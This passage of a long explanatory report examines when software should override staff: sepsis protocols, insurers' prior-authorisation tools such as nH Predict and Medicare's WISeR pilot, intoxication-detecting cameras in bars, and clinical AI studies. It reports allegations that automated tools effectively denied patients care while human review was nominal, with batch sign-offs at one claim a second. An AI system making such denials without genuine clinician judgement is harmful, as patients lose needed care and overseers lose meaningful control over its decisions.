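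This is one of the easier problems to fix. Houston Methodist's *Sepsis Order Sets Updated* describes an order screen where the doctor indicates whether the dose is 30 ml/kg and, if it isn't, selects a reason. A HealthTrust tip sheet (2026) also includes a separate option to record that no fluid bolus is indicated and why. Hospitals that copy only the smaller-dose option will still have trouble with patients who should receive no bolus.

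Performance measures can also discourage exceptions that the software allows. SEP-1 is all or nothing, so a patient who receives the right tests and antibiotics on time but misses the fluid target counts as a failure, just like a patient who received nothing. CMS (2026) cuts a hospital's annual payment increase by a quarter if it does not meet the requirements of the older reporting programme, such as submitting its data. SEP-1 now also counts towards Value-Based Purchasing, which ties payment to results. Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *SEP-1 Is Changing* (2026) warns that many health systems manage sepsis mainly to avoid penalties, and that this can frustrate clinicians and lengthen hospital stays.

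If reviewers examine 200 cases a year, one justified exception counted as a failure lowers a hospital's score by only half a percentage point. The pressure on staff may be much greater if managers send every failed case back to the doctor responsible. A hospital can reduce this pressure by having a clinician review each failure first and leave those with a good medical reason out of feedback on individual performance.

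CMS could help by accepting a documented reason for giving no fluid, as it already does for giving a small amount. The current rule encourages workarounds. For a patient with fluid overload, CMS allows a doctor to set a target of 100 ml and meet it with the liquid used to dilute an antibiotic. That case passes, but one in which the doctor writes "0 ml due to overload" fails, even though the two patients may receive almost the same treatment.

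The remaining source of rigidity is a chain of command in which staff treat the alert as final. Hart had already assessed the patient at the bedside, and better software would not have helped if the charge nurse still considered the alert decisive. He needed someone with the authority to change the order, and a physician became involved only because one happened to overhear.

When a nurse objects, the protocol should require the fluid to wait until a doctor has examined the patient, and the charge nurse should have no power to insist on it in the meantime. SCCM's suggested "sepsis huddle", in which a team meets at the bedside after a positive screen, is one way to organise this. The doctor can also test whether fluid is likely to help by raising the patient's legs, which briefly sends more blood back to the heart and, unlike an infusion, is easy to reverse. If the heart does not pump more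 in response, extra fluid probably won't help.

Nurses can continue with the rest of the protocol while someone decides about the fluid. They can draw blood, and give antibiotics if a doctor has approved them. Delay can still harm a patient in shock, so the hospital should set a short time limit for the doctor to arrive and name a substitute in case that doctor is busy. A five-minute examination takes up less than 3% of the three hours that SEP-1 allows for starting the fluid.

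## Insurers' software that overrules the treating clinician

The physician who overheard Adam Hart's argument could examine the patient and change the order. When an insurer disagrees with a doctor, the person who decides usually works far away and never meets the patient. Insurers decide only whether to pay for treatment, but for a patient facing weeks in a nursing facility, that often determines whether they get it.

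### From request to appeal

Insurers review treatment at two main points. Prior authorisation is approval that a doctor seeks before giving a treatment. In a continued-stay review, the insurer checks whether a patient already in a facility still needs to be there. The table shows a typical path through each.

| Step | Prior authorisation for a spinal injection | Continued-stay review in a nursing facility |
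|---|---|---|
| Request | The doctor sends notes and billing codes | The facility sends progress notes |
| Software | Compares the notes with coverage criteria | Predicts the length of stay from similar patients |
| First decision | Approve, or pass to a clinician | Extend cover, or pass to a physician |
| Denial | The patient goes without or pays | Cover ends on a set date, and the patient leaves or pays |
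| Appeal | The doctor argues the case or sends more evidence | The patient asks for a new decision while the bills mount |

Software that checks requests against criteria has only what the doctor's office sent, so it may treat a missing test result as a missing medical reason. If a predicted length of stay is the median for similar patients, about half of them stayed longer, so even an accurate prediction would be a poor limit on one patient's cover.

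### How UnitedHealth uses nH Predict

The best-known of these prediction tools is nH Predict, which belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. The subsidiary reviews care for Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits under contract with CMS. The patients nH Predict assesses have usually left hospital for a skilled nursing facility, which offers daily nursing or rehabilitation. The tool compares each patient with a database of about six million patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

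UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of how it uses nH Predict. The tool estimates how long a patient will stay, how much function they will regain and what help they will need afterwards. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, work with patients and facilities, and those handling continued stays use the estimates to plan discharge. Coordinators can approve cover but cannot deny it. They pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient. The company says these physicians do not rely on nH Predict.

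In the same filing, the company acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help choose when to review a patient's stay. Even by the company's account, then, a prediction can influence when a patient's cover comes into question, although the coordinator has the final say on the date. More reviews bring more chances of a mistake. If each review wrongly ended cover for 5% of the patients who still needed care, four reviews would wrongly end it for about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴).

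Frank Perry's estate is one of the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth Group. According to the company's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), Perry received a notice of non-coverage on 10 May 2023 and won a reversal on 13 May. He received a second notice on 15 May, and both his appeals against it failed. A successful appeal may therefore protect a patient for only a couple of days, though these dates don't show that nH Predict prompted either notice.

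### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The plaintiffs mainly allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny cover. The table separates what they allege from what the court has decided.

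| Allegation | UnitedHealth's response | Position in court |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict took the place of physicians in denying cover | Only physicians deny cover, and they do not rely on the tool | Undecided |
| The company broke its contracts with members | Denied | The claim is going ahead |
| The company broke various state laws | Denied, and federal law bars the claims | Dismissed |
| The tool has a 90% error rate | Denied | Undecided |

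On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the contract's implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the court can examine whether the company kept to that. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that the ruling avoided the Medicare Act by separating the denial of benefits from the insurer's promise about how it would decide.

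A victory on that ground would help the plaintiffs, but it might not establish whether any patient needed more care. Insurers could also avoid similar claims by no longer promising members that physicians decide, unless another rule required them to have physicians decide.

In an *Order* (2026) of 9 March, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to produce documents about the purpose of the nH Predict tool, including whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and about the internal board that oversees the company's use of AI. UnitedHealth can withhold the source code, the underlying data and the medical guidelines. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what managers wanted from the tool without being able to test how well it predicts. The order expressly defers the question of whether the company used the tool to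 make coverage decisions.

The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019. Because UnitedHealthcare adopted both at once, it is impossible to tell from the increase how much each contributed. naviHealth could have applied stricter policies without any prediction tool.

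At a hearing on 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October (*Minute Entry*, 2026). UnitedHealth filed its latest answer on 4 September, again denying liability. The court has not certified the case as a class action.

### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The 90% figure comes from appeals. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's summary of the complaint, patients appealed only about 0.2% of denials, and about 90% of those appeals succeeded. Out of 10,000 denials, that means about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody has re-examined the other 9,980.

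The share of all denials that were wrong depends on those unexamined cases:

share wrong = a × r + (1 − a) × f

Here a is the share of denials that patients appeal, r is the share of appealed denials that were wrong, and f is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every reversal counts as an error, the complaint's figures put the share of all denials that were wrong at 0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × f. The 90% reversal rate is therefore compatible with any share from 0.18%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong.

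The appealed cases are also unlikely to be typical. Patients and doctors have more reason to appeal when their case is strong, which would make f lower than r. But a confused patient with no family nearby may never appeal, however strong the case. A reversal doesn't prove that the denial was a mistake, because the doctor may have supplied a crucial document only on appeal, and an unsuccessful appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right.

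Better data exist for requests to enter a nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a 2026 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

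For every 1,000 denials, there were therefore 180 appeals and 171 reversals. If each reversal corrected an error and each failed appeal was rightly decided, between 17% and 99% of all denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were. Even the lower figure is worrying. HHS OIG concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and it was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

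naviHealth handled half of these requests and denied 14%, compared with 11% when insurers did the work themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. Critics often cite this figure alongside the lawsuit, but it probably says little about nH Predict. UnitedHealth's filing states that coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023, more than a year before the inspector general's data. If that is correct, something else produced those denials.

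naviHealth's highest denial rates point the same way. Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that it denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either. Withdrawing the tool might therefore leave many of the denials in place, because reviewers working to strict policies can refuse a great deal of care unaided.

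An inspector or insurer could estimate the share of unappealed denials that were wrong by having independent clinicians review a random sample without knowing the original decision. A sample of 400 cases would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If each case took an hour, the review would take ten clinicians a week. To find out what the software contributed, the reviewers would also need its prediction or recommendation in each case.

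### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly, has seldom required prior authorisation. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports fewer than 400,000 reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 CMS began testing much wider use of prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, through a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model.

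The pilot covers 41 services, including steroid injections into the spine, skin substitutes for wounds and implants that stimulate nerves, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Six technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. Providers can skip prior authorisation, but a vendor then reviews the claim after treatment and before Medicare pays. A doctor who does this risks giving an expensive treatment that nobody pays for.

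CMS requires a licensed clinician to make the final decision in its prior authorization pilot, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. CMS pays each vendor a share of the spending that its reviews prevent, adjusted for performance. Vendors therefore have a financial reason to refuse doubtful requests, and the clinician who signs the refusal works for or with the company that benefits.

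The pilot has reduced the use of the targeted services. HealthDay describes a research letter in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in the pilot states, so a nationwide decline would not count as an effect of WISeR. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the first six months, and the other targeted services by 19.5%. TechTarget reports that the use of services outside the programme did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the declines.

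Neprash said the study does not yet show whether the care that patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary. Nor does it show whether vendors refused the missing treatments, delayed them or discouraged doctors from requesting them. Delays would matter particularly in the first six months, because if a vendor took weeks to clear its early backlog, some of the missing injections may have been given in July.

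HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, relaying investigations by The Washington Post and The Seattle Times, describes one such delay, in which a patient in Washington state waited over two months for a treatment that let him walk without pain. An executive at an Ohio urology practice estimated that requests took two weeks, compared with the 72 hours proposed under the model. In Arizona, doctors reported spending more than an hour on the phone trying to arrange a conversation with a reviewer, then waiting weeks for it.

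These accounts come from people with reason to complain, so they don't show how common the problems were. CMS's own records are harder to dismiss. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued to obtain them, and *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) announced the release of about 1,000 pages, including vendors' contracts, status reports and providers' complaints. TechTarget reports that within three months of launch CMS had asked at least four of the six vendors for information or a plan to correct problems. In these requests, CMS described slow responses, technical failures and poor communication with providers.

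### The payers' case

Treating doctors have financial interests too, and an insurer that always deferred to them would pay for unnecessary treatment. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so a clinic that gives more injections earns more. CMS estimates that waste accounts for 25% of all American health spending, a substantial part of it from fraud, abuse and low-value services. Unnecessary treatment can also harm patients, because a spinal injection that does no good still carries a risk of infection.

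In its court filing, UnitedHealth argues that Congress set up Medicare Advantage partly so that private plans could control costs, and it quotes CMS describing reviews of this kind as an important way to reduce inappropriate care. Some appeals data also support the insurers. According to the American Hospital Association, insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, so most stood, although the insurers were judging their own decisions.

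The 25% estimate shows that waste exists, but not that prior authorisation removes it accurately. Prices may also matter more than volume. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* cites an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF that found WISeR's savings came largely from one treatment whose manufacturers had inflated its cost. If so, Medicare could save much of the money by paying less for that product, without reviewing individual patients' cases.

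Payers also say that software speeds up approvals. Cohere Health, the WISeR vendor in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". This division of labour is sensible because patients whose requests plainly meet every criterion gain nothing by waiting for a human to confirm it, and clinicians have more time for difficult cases.

Officials in Texas estimated that the reviewers approved only 62% of requests on the first attempt. The other 38% needed more work, even if many only lacked a document. A reviewer who receives a request also knows that the software has declined to approve it, which may make the case look weaker than it is. Whether WISeR saves time overall depends on how long both groups wait, which a vendor could show by publishing the median and the slowest tenth of its response times.

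### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

Several states now restrict automated denials. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only licensed physicians and other qualified health professionals to decide medical necessity. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

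The Arizona wording is the most useful of the three for a patient whose insurer already has a doctor sign every denial, because it covers how the doctor must decide as well as who decides. It is also the hardest to enforce, because an inspector can easily check whether a doctor signed a form but needs much more information to tell whether she thought about the case.

State laws of this kind will probably do little for Medicare Advantage members, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case lost most of their state claims for that reason.

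### Does a signature mean that someone reviewed the case?

According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a complaint against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors sign off on denials in batches, at about one claim a second. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that patients asked a California federal court in October to approve a class of three million.

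If the allegation is true, a doctor approved every denial but could not have read the patients' records. In an eight-hour day, a doctor could deny 28,800 claims at one second each, but only 48 at ten minutes each. Batch decisions may be reasonable when a fixed rule excludes the claim, such as when the plan never covers a test for the stated diagnosis, but they are unreasonable when the denial depends on whether the particular patient needs the treatment.

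A longer review is better only if the reviewer is free to disagree. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day projection, 1% is less than five hours. Such a target would leave almost no room for judgement if it applied to each patient. If it applied to the average across a caseload, a coordinator could balance one patient's long recovery against another's short one, but she would still have an incentive to refer slow recoveries to a physician for possible denial.

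The physician could then decide every case he saw carefully and still not correct this pressure, because the target would influence which cases reached him and when. A law that covers only the final denial would not address it. The March order requires UnitedHealth to produce documents, going back to November 2017, on how coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined. Those documents could show how the target worked and whether managers enforced it.

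Critics of WISeR doubt that its clinicians provide much protection either. They told TechTarget that reviewers with heavy workloads will often defer to the AI, and EFF argues that "having a human in the loop is probably not enough". Experiments have tested whether reviewers catch a system's errors, but WISeR's own records could show more directly whether its clinicians do. CMS could require each vendor to report how long clinicians spend on a denial, whether they opened the patient's notes and how often they approved a request that the software had not. It could also stop basing vendors' pay on the spending they avert, so that approving a doubtful request would not cost the clinician's employer money.

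## How accurate staff and machines are at the same judgement

Whether software should override a nurse or a bartender depends partly on how accurately they judge without it. A fair comparison would give staff and software the same cases, score both against the same correct answers, and count false alarms as well as missed cases. Very few studies do all of this. Researchers have tested bar staff and cameras in different ways, and in hospitals they have mostly compared staff who have software with staff who don't.

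### What actors reveal about bar staff

Researchers usually test bar staff by sending in a sober actor who pretends to be drunk and orders a drink. In the Bay Area study, only 21% of venues refused. *Sales to Apparently Intoxicated Customers in Three States* (Buller, Woodall and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff served the actors on 56.5% of 356 visits in California, New Mexico and Washington State. In Minnesota, 98% of 396 venues served actors who slurred their words, fumbled and seemed disoriented, according to Newswise. *Propensity of alcohol establishments to sell to obviously intoxicated patrons* (2006), which used data from 2001, reports sales in 65% of attempts.

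| Where | Size of study | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Midwestern United States, 2001 | 231 venues | 35% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 300 venues | 21% |
| California, New Mexico and Washington | 356 visits | 43.5% |
| Minnesota, during the COVID-19 pandemic | 396 venues | 2% |
| Sweden, 2016 | 146 venues | 76.7% |

The rates differ too much for any one to represent bar staff in general. The Minnesota venues were short of staff, and the state had relaxed its alcohol restrictions. *Long-term effects of an alcohol prevention program at licensed premises* reports that the Swedish rate rose from 5% in 1996 to 46.6% in 1999 and 70% in 2001. A camera that outperformed Swedish servers in 1996 might have done worse than later servers.

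These studies measure whether servers are willing to refuse a drunk customer as well as whether they can recognise one. *Professional Development to Improve Responsible Beverage Service Training*, the plan for a trial of server training, explains that its actors sway, slur, stumble and fumble with cash because those signs give the server a clear choice. The actors also record whether a server hands over the drink reluctantly, with a joke, or with a warning that there will be no more. A server who gives that warning has recognised the problem but served the drink anyway.

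The Swedish figures also suggest that servers' willingness to refuse service matters a great deal. It is more plausible that the prevention programme made them readier to refuse than that they became fifteen times better at spotting drunkenness in 20 years. In the Bay Area, staff refused 31% of the women but only 8% of the men, according to Norton. Servers may find it harder to tell when a man is drunk, and they may also be less willing to argue with men.

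Recognition still plays a part, since Buller and colleagues found more sales when the actor's signs were less obvious. They also found that about 42% of venues served the actor on one visit and refused on the other, so a customer's chance of being refused may depend on who is behind the bar that night and how busy they are. Staff refused more often in New Mexico and Washington than in California. Buller and colleagues think well-established server training may be the reason, though the states can differ in many other ways.

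Actor studies do not include sober customers who have a limp or a speech impediment, so they show how often staff miss a drunk customer but not how often they wrongly refuse a sober one. In the terms used earlier, they estimate sensitivity but not specificity.

A case in New South Wales shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards whether staff failed to notice that a customer was drunk or noticed and failed to act. Open Magazine's *The Australian Pub That Lost Its Licence*, which draws on AFP and LADbible, reports that staff at the Gladstone Hotel in Stockton served a customer 19 beers, a tequila and a Cointreau over about five hours in March 2024. On an earlier visit he had drunk 22 beers and a shot. Witnesses saw him stumble into furniture, and security cameras recorded him collapsing in the street after he left.

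The bar manager said the customer had seemed fine apart from a slight stumble. Liquor & Gaming NSW concluded that staff should have noticed several signs and acted on them much earlier, and in 2026 the magazine reported sanctions against the managers. Whether or not the manager's account is accurate, a tally of 21 drinks in five hours would have been enough for him to act on, even if he was not good at reading faces. A tap with a volume limit would have locked long before the customer reached that total.

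### Cameras that look for drunkenness

A drink counter cannot measure how drunk someone is, so several research groups have built systems that check a person's face or walk for signs of intoxication. Edith Cowan University's *Facing the music* reports almost 90% accuracy for one system that uses video of a driver's face.

The videos come from *Estimating Blood Alcohol Level Through Facial Features for Driver Impairment Assessment* (Keshtkaran, von Berg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 60 healthy volunteers aged 19 to 76, 54 of them white. Each volunteer drove a simulator for ten minutes while sober, then drank until a breathalyser showed a blood alcohol level of 0.05 to 0.07% and drove again. After more drinks, they drove a third time at 0.08% or above.

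Keshtkaran and colleagues' own system measured head movement, gaze, face shape and how open the eyes were. It sorted the videos into the three levels with 75% accuracy, but it needed sober footage of each person as a baseline. They suggest that this could work for a family car or a company fleet, where the drivers are known, but might not for rental cars. The same difficulty would arise in a bar where the customers are strangers.

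In *Jack of many Faces*, Tariq, Masek and colleagues trained a newer network, which appears not to need a sober baseline, on the same 180 videos. It was 87% accurate at telling the three levels apart and 90% accurate at separating drivers at 0.08% or above from the rest. But only a third of the videos show drivers at 0.08% or above, so always answering "below 0.08%" would be right 67% of the time.

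The order of the drives raises another doubt, because every volunteer drove sober first and at their most drunk last, and no comparison group did three drives without alcohol. By the third drive the volunteers had spent a long time at the test site, and some were probably tired or bored. A network could have learned to detect tiredness or boredom in addition to alcohol.

Tariq and colleagues also detected drowsiness with 95% accuracy, but in a separate set of videos, so the network was never tested on telling tired people from drunk ones. A version they tuned on the drunk-driving videos scored 90% on the drowsiness videos, which they present as evidence that the network generalises well. For a bar this would be a weakness, because it suggests that tiredness and alcohol change the face in similar ways and that the network would have difficulty telling them apart. Keshtkaran and colleagues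 similarly found that drinkers looked weary because their eyes were less open.

A camera that analyses how people walk might suit a bar better, since customers have to walk in. *Эта система вычислит пьяного водителя*, an article in the Russian motoring magazine За рулем, describes a system from the National University of Colombia that tracks 20 points on the body and compares the speed, rhythm and symmetry of a person's walk with a sober reference. The researchers tested it on recordings of volunteers who had drunk alcohol and claim 93% accuracy.

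The magazine omits the sample size, the blood alcohol levels and how the researchers established who was drunk. It also confuses accuracy with sensitivity when it interprets 93% to mean that the system would recognise nine out of ten drunk people. Until the missing details are available, a bar has little reason to rely on the figure.

Related research gives some idea of what accuracy is plausible. *DUI Detection From Gait Using a Multichannel 1DCNN-Attention-BiLSTM Framework* describes earlier systems that used a smartphone's motion sensors and reached 70% and then 89% accuracy. *Recognition of Gait Alterations Induced by Alcohol-Impairment Simulation Goggles* tested people who wore vision-distorting goggles instead of drinking alcohol, and concludes only that its best models come close to what low-stakes screening would need. Good recordings of drunk people are scarce, which *Detection of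 Intoxicated Individuals from Facial Video Sequences* (2025) calls a substantial obstacle.

### What 93% accuracy would mean in a bar

Suppose a gait camera really did have a sensitivity and a specificity of 93%, and 5% of a bar's customers were drunk. Its positive predictive value (PPV) would be:

PPV = (0.93 × 0.05) / (0.93 × 0.05 + 0.07 × 0.95) = 41%

Among 2,000 customers, 100 would be drunk and the camera would flag 93 of them. It would also flag 133 of the 1,900 sober customers. If the bar refused everyone the camera flagged, most of the people it turned away would be sober.

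At a Swedish music festival described in *Compliance to the Alcohol Law*, a third of visitors were heavily intoxicated, so 87% of the same camera's flags would be correct. But servers there already refused about 73% of actors, so the camera would have added less than in the Bay Area.

The table compares four ways of using the camera and staff for the 2,000 customers. The third row assumes, for illustration, that staff who speak to a flagged customer decide correctly nine times out of ten. The fourth assumes that staff refuse flagged drunk customers no more often than the Bay Area staff refused actors.

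| Who decides | Drunk customers refused, of 100 | Sober customers refused, of 1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 93 | 133 |
| Staff alone, at the Bay Area rate | 21 | Unknown |
| Staff check everyone the camera flags | 84 | 13 |
| The same, but staff rarely refuse | 20 | Unknown |

A camera would help staff who are willing to refuse service to drunk customers but too busy to watch everyone, because they would need to speak to 226 customers instead of 2,000. It would do very little for staff who knowingly serve drunk customers. A manager could review the flags later and ask why staff had kept pouring, which might make them more willing to refuse, but the manager could also do this with ordinary security footage.

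The figures for cameras and staff are not strictly comparable, because camera developers defined drunkenness by breathalyser readings, whereas researchers who tested staff with actors defined it by behaviour. A perfect blood-alcohol detector would correctly classify every actor as sober, but a server who refused to serve one would also be right, because the law concerns visible intoxication.

A camera in a bar would also need a different threshold from one in a car. Many people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05% show few signs of it, and a bar can lawfully serve them another drink. A camera set to the driving limit would flag them repeatedly, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

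### Tiredness, illness and disability

The 133 sober customers would not be a random selection. За рулем reports that the Colombian system can mistake tiredness, illness or a physical disability for drunkenness. Tiredness might cause this mistake once, but Parkinson's disease or an artificial leg could cause it on every visit.

Developers could test for this by recording sober people with these conditions and reporting the specificity for each group. Keshtkaran and colleagues studied only healthy volunteers and excluded anyone who had a condition or took a medicine that made drinking unsafe, so their study provides little evidence about the customers a camera is most likely to misjudge.

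Thailand has chosen a standard set of tests that staff can carry out without any technology. Its government had banned sales to drunk customers without specifying how sellers should identify them. Guidelines that took effect in March 2026 now describe three tests, which The Thaiger's *Thailand introduces guidelines for intoxication checks before alcohol sales* sets out:

- With eyes closed, the customer stretches out an arm and then touches their nose. They fail if they miss by more than a centimetre or their hand shakes noticeably.
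- The customer takes ten steps heel to toe along a straight line, turns and walks ten steps back. Two or more faults, such as stepping off the line or using the arms for balance, mean that the customer is intoxicated.
- The customer stands on one leg for 30 seconds while counting aloud. Swaying, putting the foot down or using the arms for balance counts as a failure.

The walking test resembles one that American police use. *Virtual Breathalyzer* explains that an officer asks a driver to take nine steps each way and looks for seven signs of impairment, two or more of which suggest intoxication. Police use the test as a preliminary to a breathalyser, but a Thai bar that follows the guidelines may have no second check.

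The tests could easily misjudge the same people as the camera does. A sober customer with a bad hip might fail two of the three, and a practised drinker might pass them all. The guidelines also list signs such as red eyes and slurred speech, but these count only if the customer smells of alcohol, which should prevent some mistakes.

Even so, a server can ask about the hip before starting, and a customer who fails can see why. The tests also give a reluctant server a rule to point to, which may matter more than their accuracy if reluctance is the main problem. But asking a customer to stand on one leg in a crowded bar may provoke the argument the server hoped to avoid. The tests will need trials in real bars, ideally with both drunk customers and sober ones who have balance problems.

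### Clinical studies that favour the software

The best clinical results come from systems that alert staff to patients who need help. Thomas Nahass and colleagues (2026) studied an alert based on the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores hospital patients every 15 minutes on their risk of serious decline. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the death rate among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system went live. The share of stays with a call to the rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse, rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

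Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that before relying on the alert, the hospitals adjusted it because it was oversensitive. They then sent the most serious alerts, for scores of 60 or more, to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the attending doctor.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement. The odds of dying fell by 24% in the raw data and by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, which suggests that patients in the later period were at somewhat lower risk to begin with. The additional calls probably do not explain all of the remaining fall. For every 100 patients, there were about 12 more stays with a call and 4.5 fewer deaths, so more than a third of those calls would have had to save a life to account for it. Earlier calls and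 better-trained staff probably contributed too.

Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the study, said that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". The software only called for someone to come, so the study, like the large trial of sepsis alerts, supports using software to prompt clinical judgement but not to replace it.

An earlier study of the same score, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), has a stronger design, called regression discontinuity. It covers 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. Staff received an alert only when a patient's score passed a threshold, and nurses and doctors then followed a joint procedure. Patients just above the threshold were about as ill as those just below it, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably came from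 the alert and the procedure.

The intervention reduced the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. That result applies mainly to patients near the threshold, and it does not show how much of the reduction came from the alert and how much from the joint procedure. The study also counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas the New Jersey hospitals deliberately increased the number of calls. Both choices can make sense, since a nurse and doctor who act early may not need the rapid response team, so a hospital cannot tell from the number of calls alone whether its system is working.

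The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden came closer to testing software as a replacement, because software took over part of the radiologists' work. Researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram and sent most to a single radiologist. In the first results, from 2023, radiologists using the software did 44% fewer readings and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the standard group.

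A radiologist still read every mammogram, with the software's findings available. The trial therefore supports replacing the second reader for most women, but it didn't test screening without any radiologist. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm.

A 2026 study in *Science* compared a language model with doctors. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 reports that researchers gave the model the unedited records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At triage, when the least information was available, the model identified the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases. Two attending doctors did so in 55.3% and 50%.

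Those percentages correspond to 51, 42 and 38 patients, so the model beat the better doctor by nine patients. The result is impressive, but two doctors at one hospital are a small sample. The model also averaged 89% on treatment decisions, compared with 34% for doctors using their usual reference material. That gap may partly reflect how the researchers scored the answers, because doctors who made the wrong decision two times out of three would do far more visible harm than they do.

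The model worked only from text, without scans or a physical examination. Staff had written that text after seeing the patient, so the study cannot show how the model would perform if nobody had asked the questions or noticed the pallor. The study also did not measure whether patients would have fared better. The researchers do not claim that the model can replace doctors, and they call for prospective trials in real care.

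### When accuracy justifies letting the system prevail

Even a large difference in accuracy does not settle who should make the final decision, because an employer needs a rule only for the cases where staff and the system disagree. In an invented example, both answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients, and the system is right 900 times and staff 800 times.

| | Staff right | Staff wrong |
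|---|---|---|
| System right | 760 | 140 |
| System wrong | 40 | 60 |

Staff and the system disagree about 180 patients, and the system is right about 140 of them. If the employer must always follow one or the other, it should follow the system. But it can do better by letting staff override the system when they can point to something the system had no access to, such as a dialysis catheter. Suppose staff did this for 30 of the 40 patients they were right about and 10 of the 140 they were wrong about. The number of correct decisions would rise from 900 to 920.

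The gain depends on staff using this exception carefully. If they mistakenly used it for 30 of the 140, the gain would disappear, and with more mistakes than that, patients would be better off if the system always prevailed. A hospital that wants to limit staff overrides therefore needs to know how often staff are right when they give a specific reason.

The case for the system is strongest when it has all the information that matters. A till can count drinks more reliably than a bartender on a busy night, so a limit on drinks can reasonably bind the bartender, as long as they can still refuse a customer sooner. Similarly, most of what a radiologist needs to read a mammogram is in the image. The case is much weaker for a sepsis score such as Epic's, because the nurse can see and talk to the patient.

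The harm a mistake could cause also matters. A hospital can reasonably let a moderately accurate sepsis score require someone to examine the patient, but it would need much better evidence before letting the score dictate treatment.

On the present evidence, a gait camera should not be used to refuse customers service automatically. Its accuracy in bars is unknown, and it cannot take account of what a customer tells the bartender, such as that they have an artificial leg. A venue could still require staff to speak to anyone the camera flags before serving them another drink. If staff still serve people who are plainly drunk after speaking to them, a more accurate camera will not help, and the venue should turn to training and enforcement.

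## Whether staff can override the system in practice

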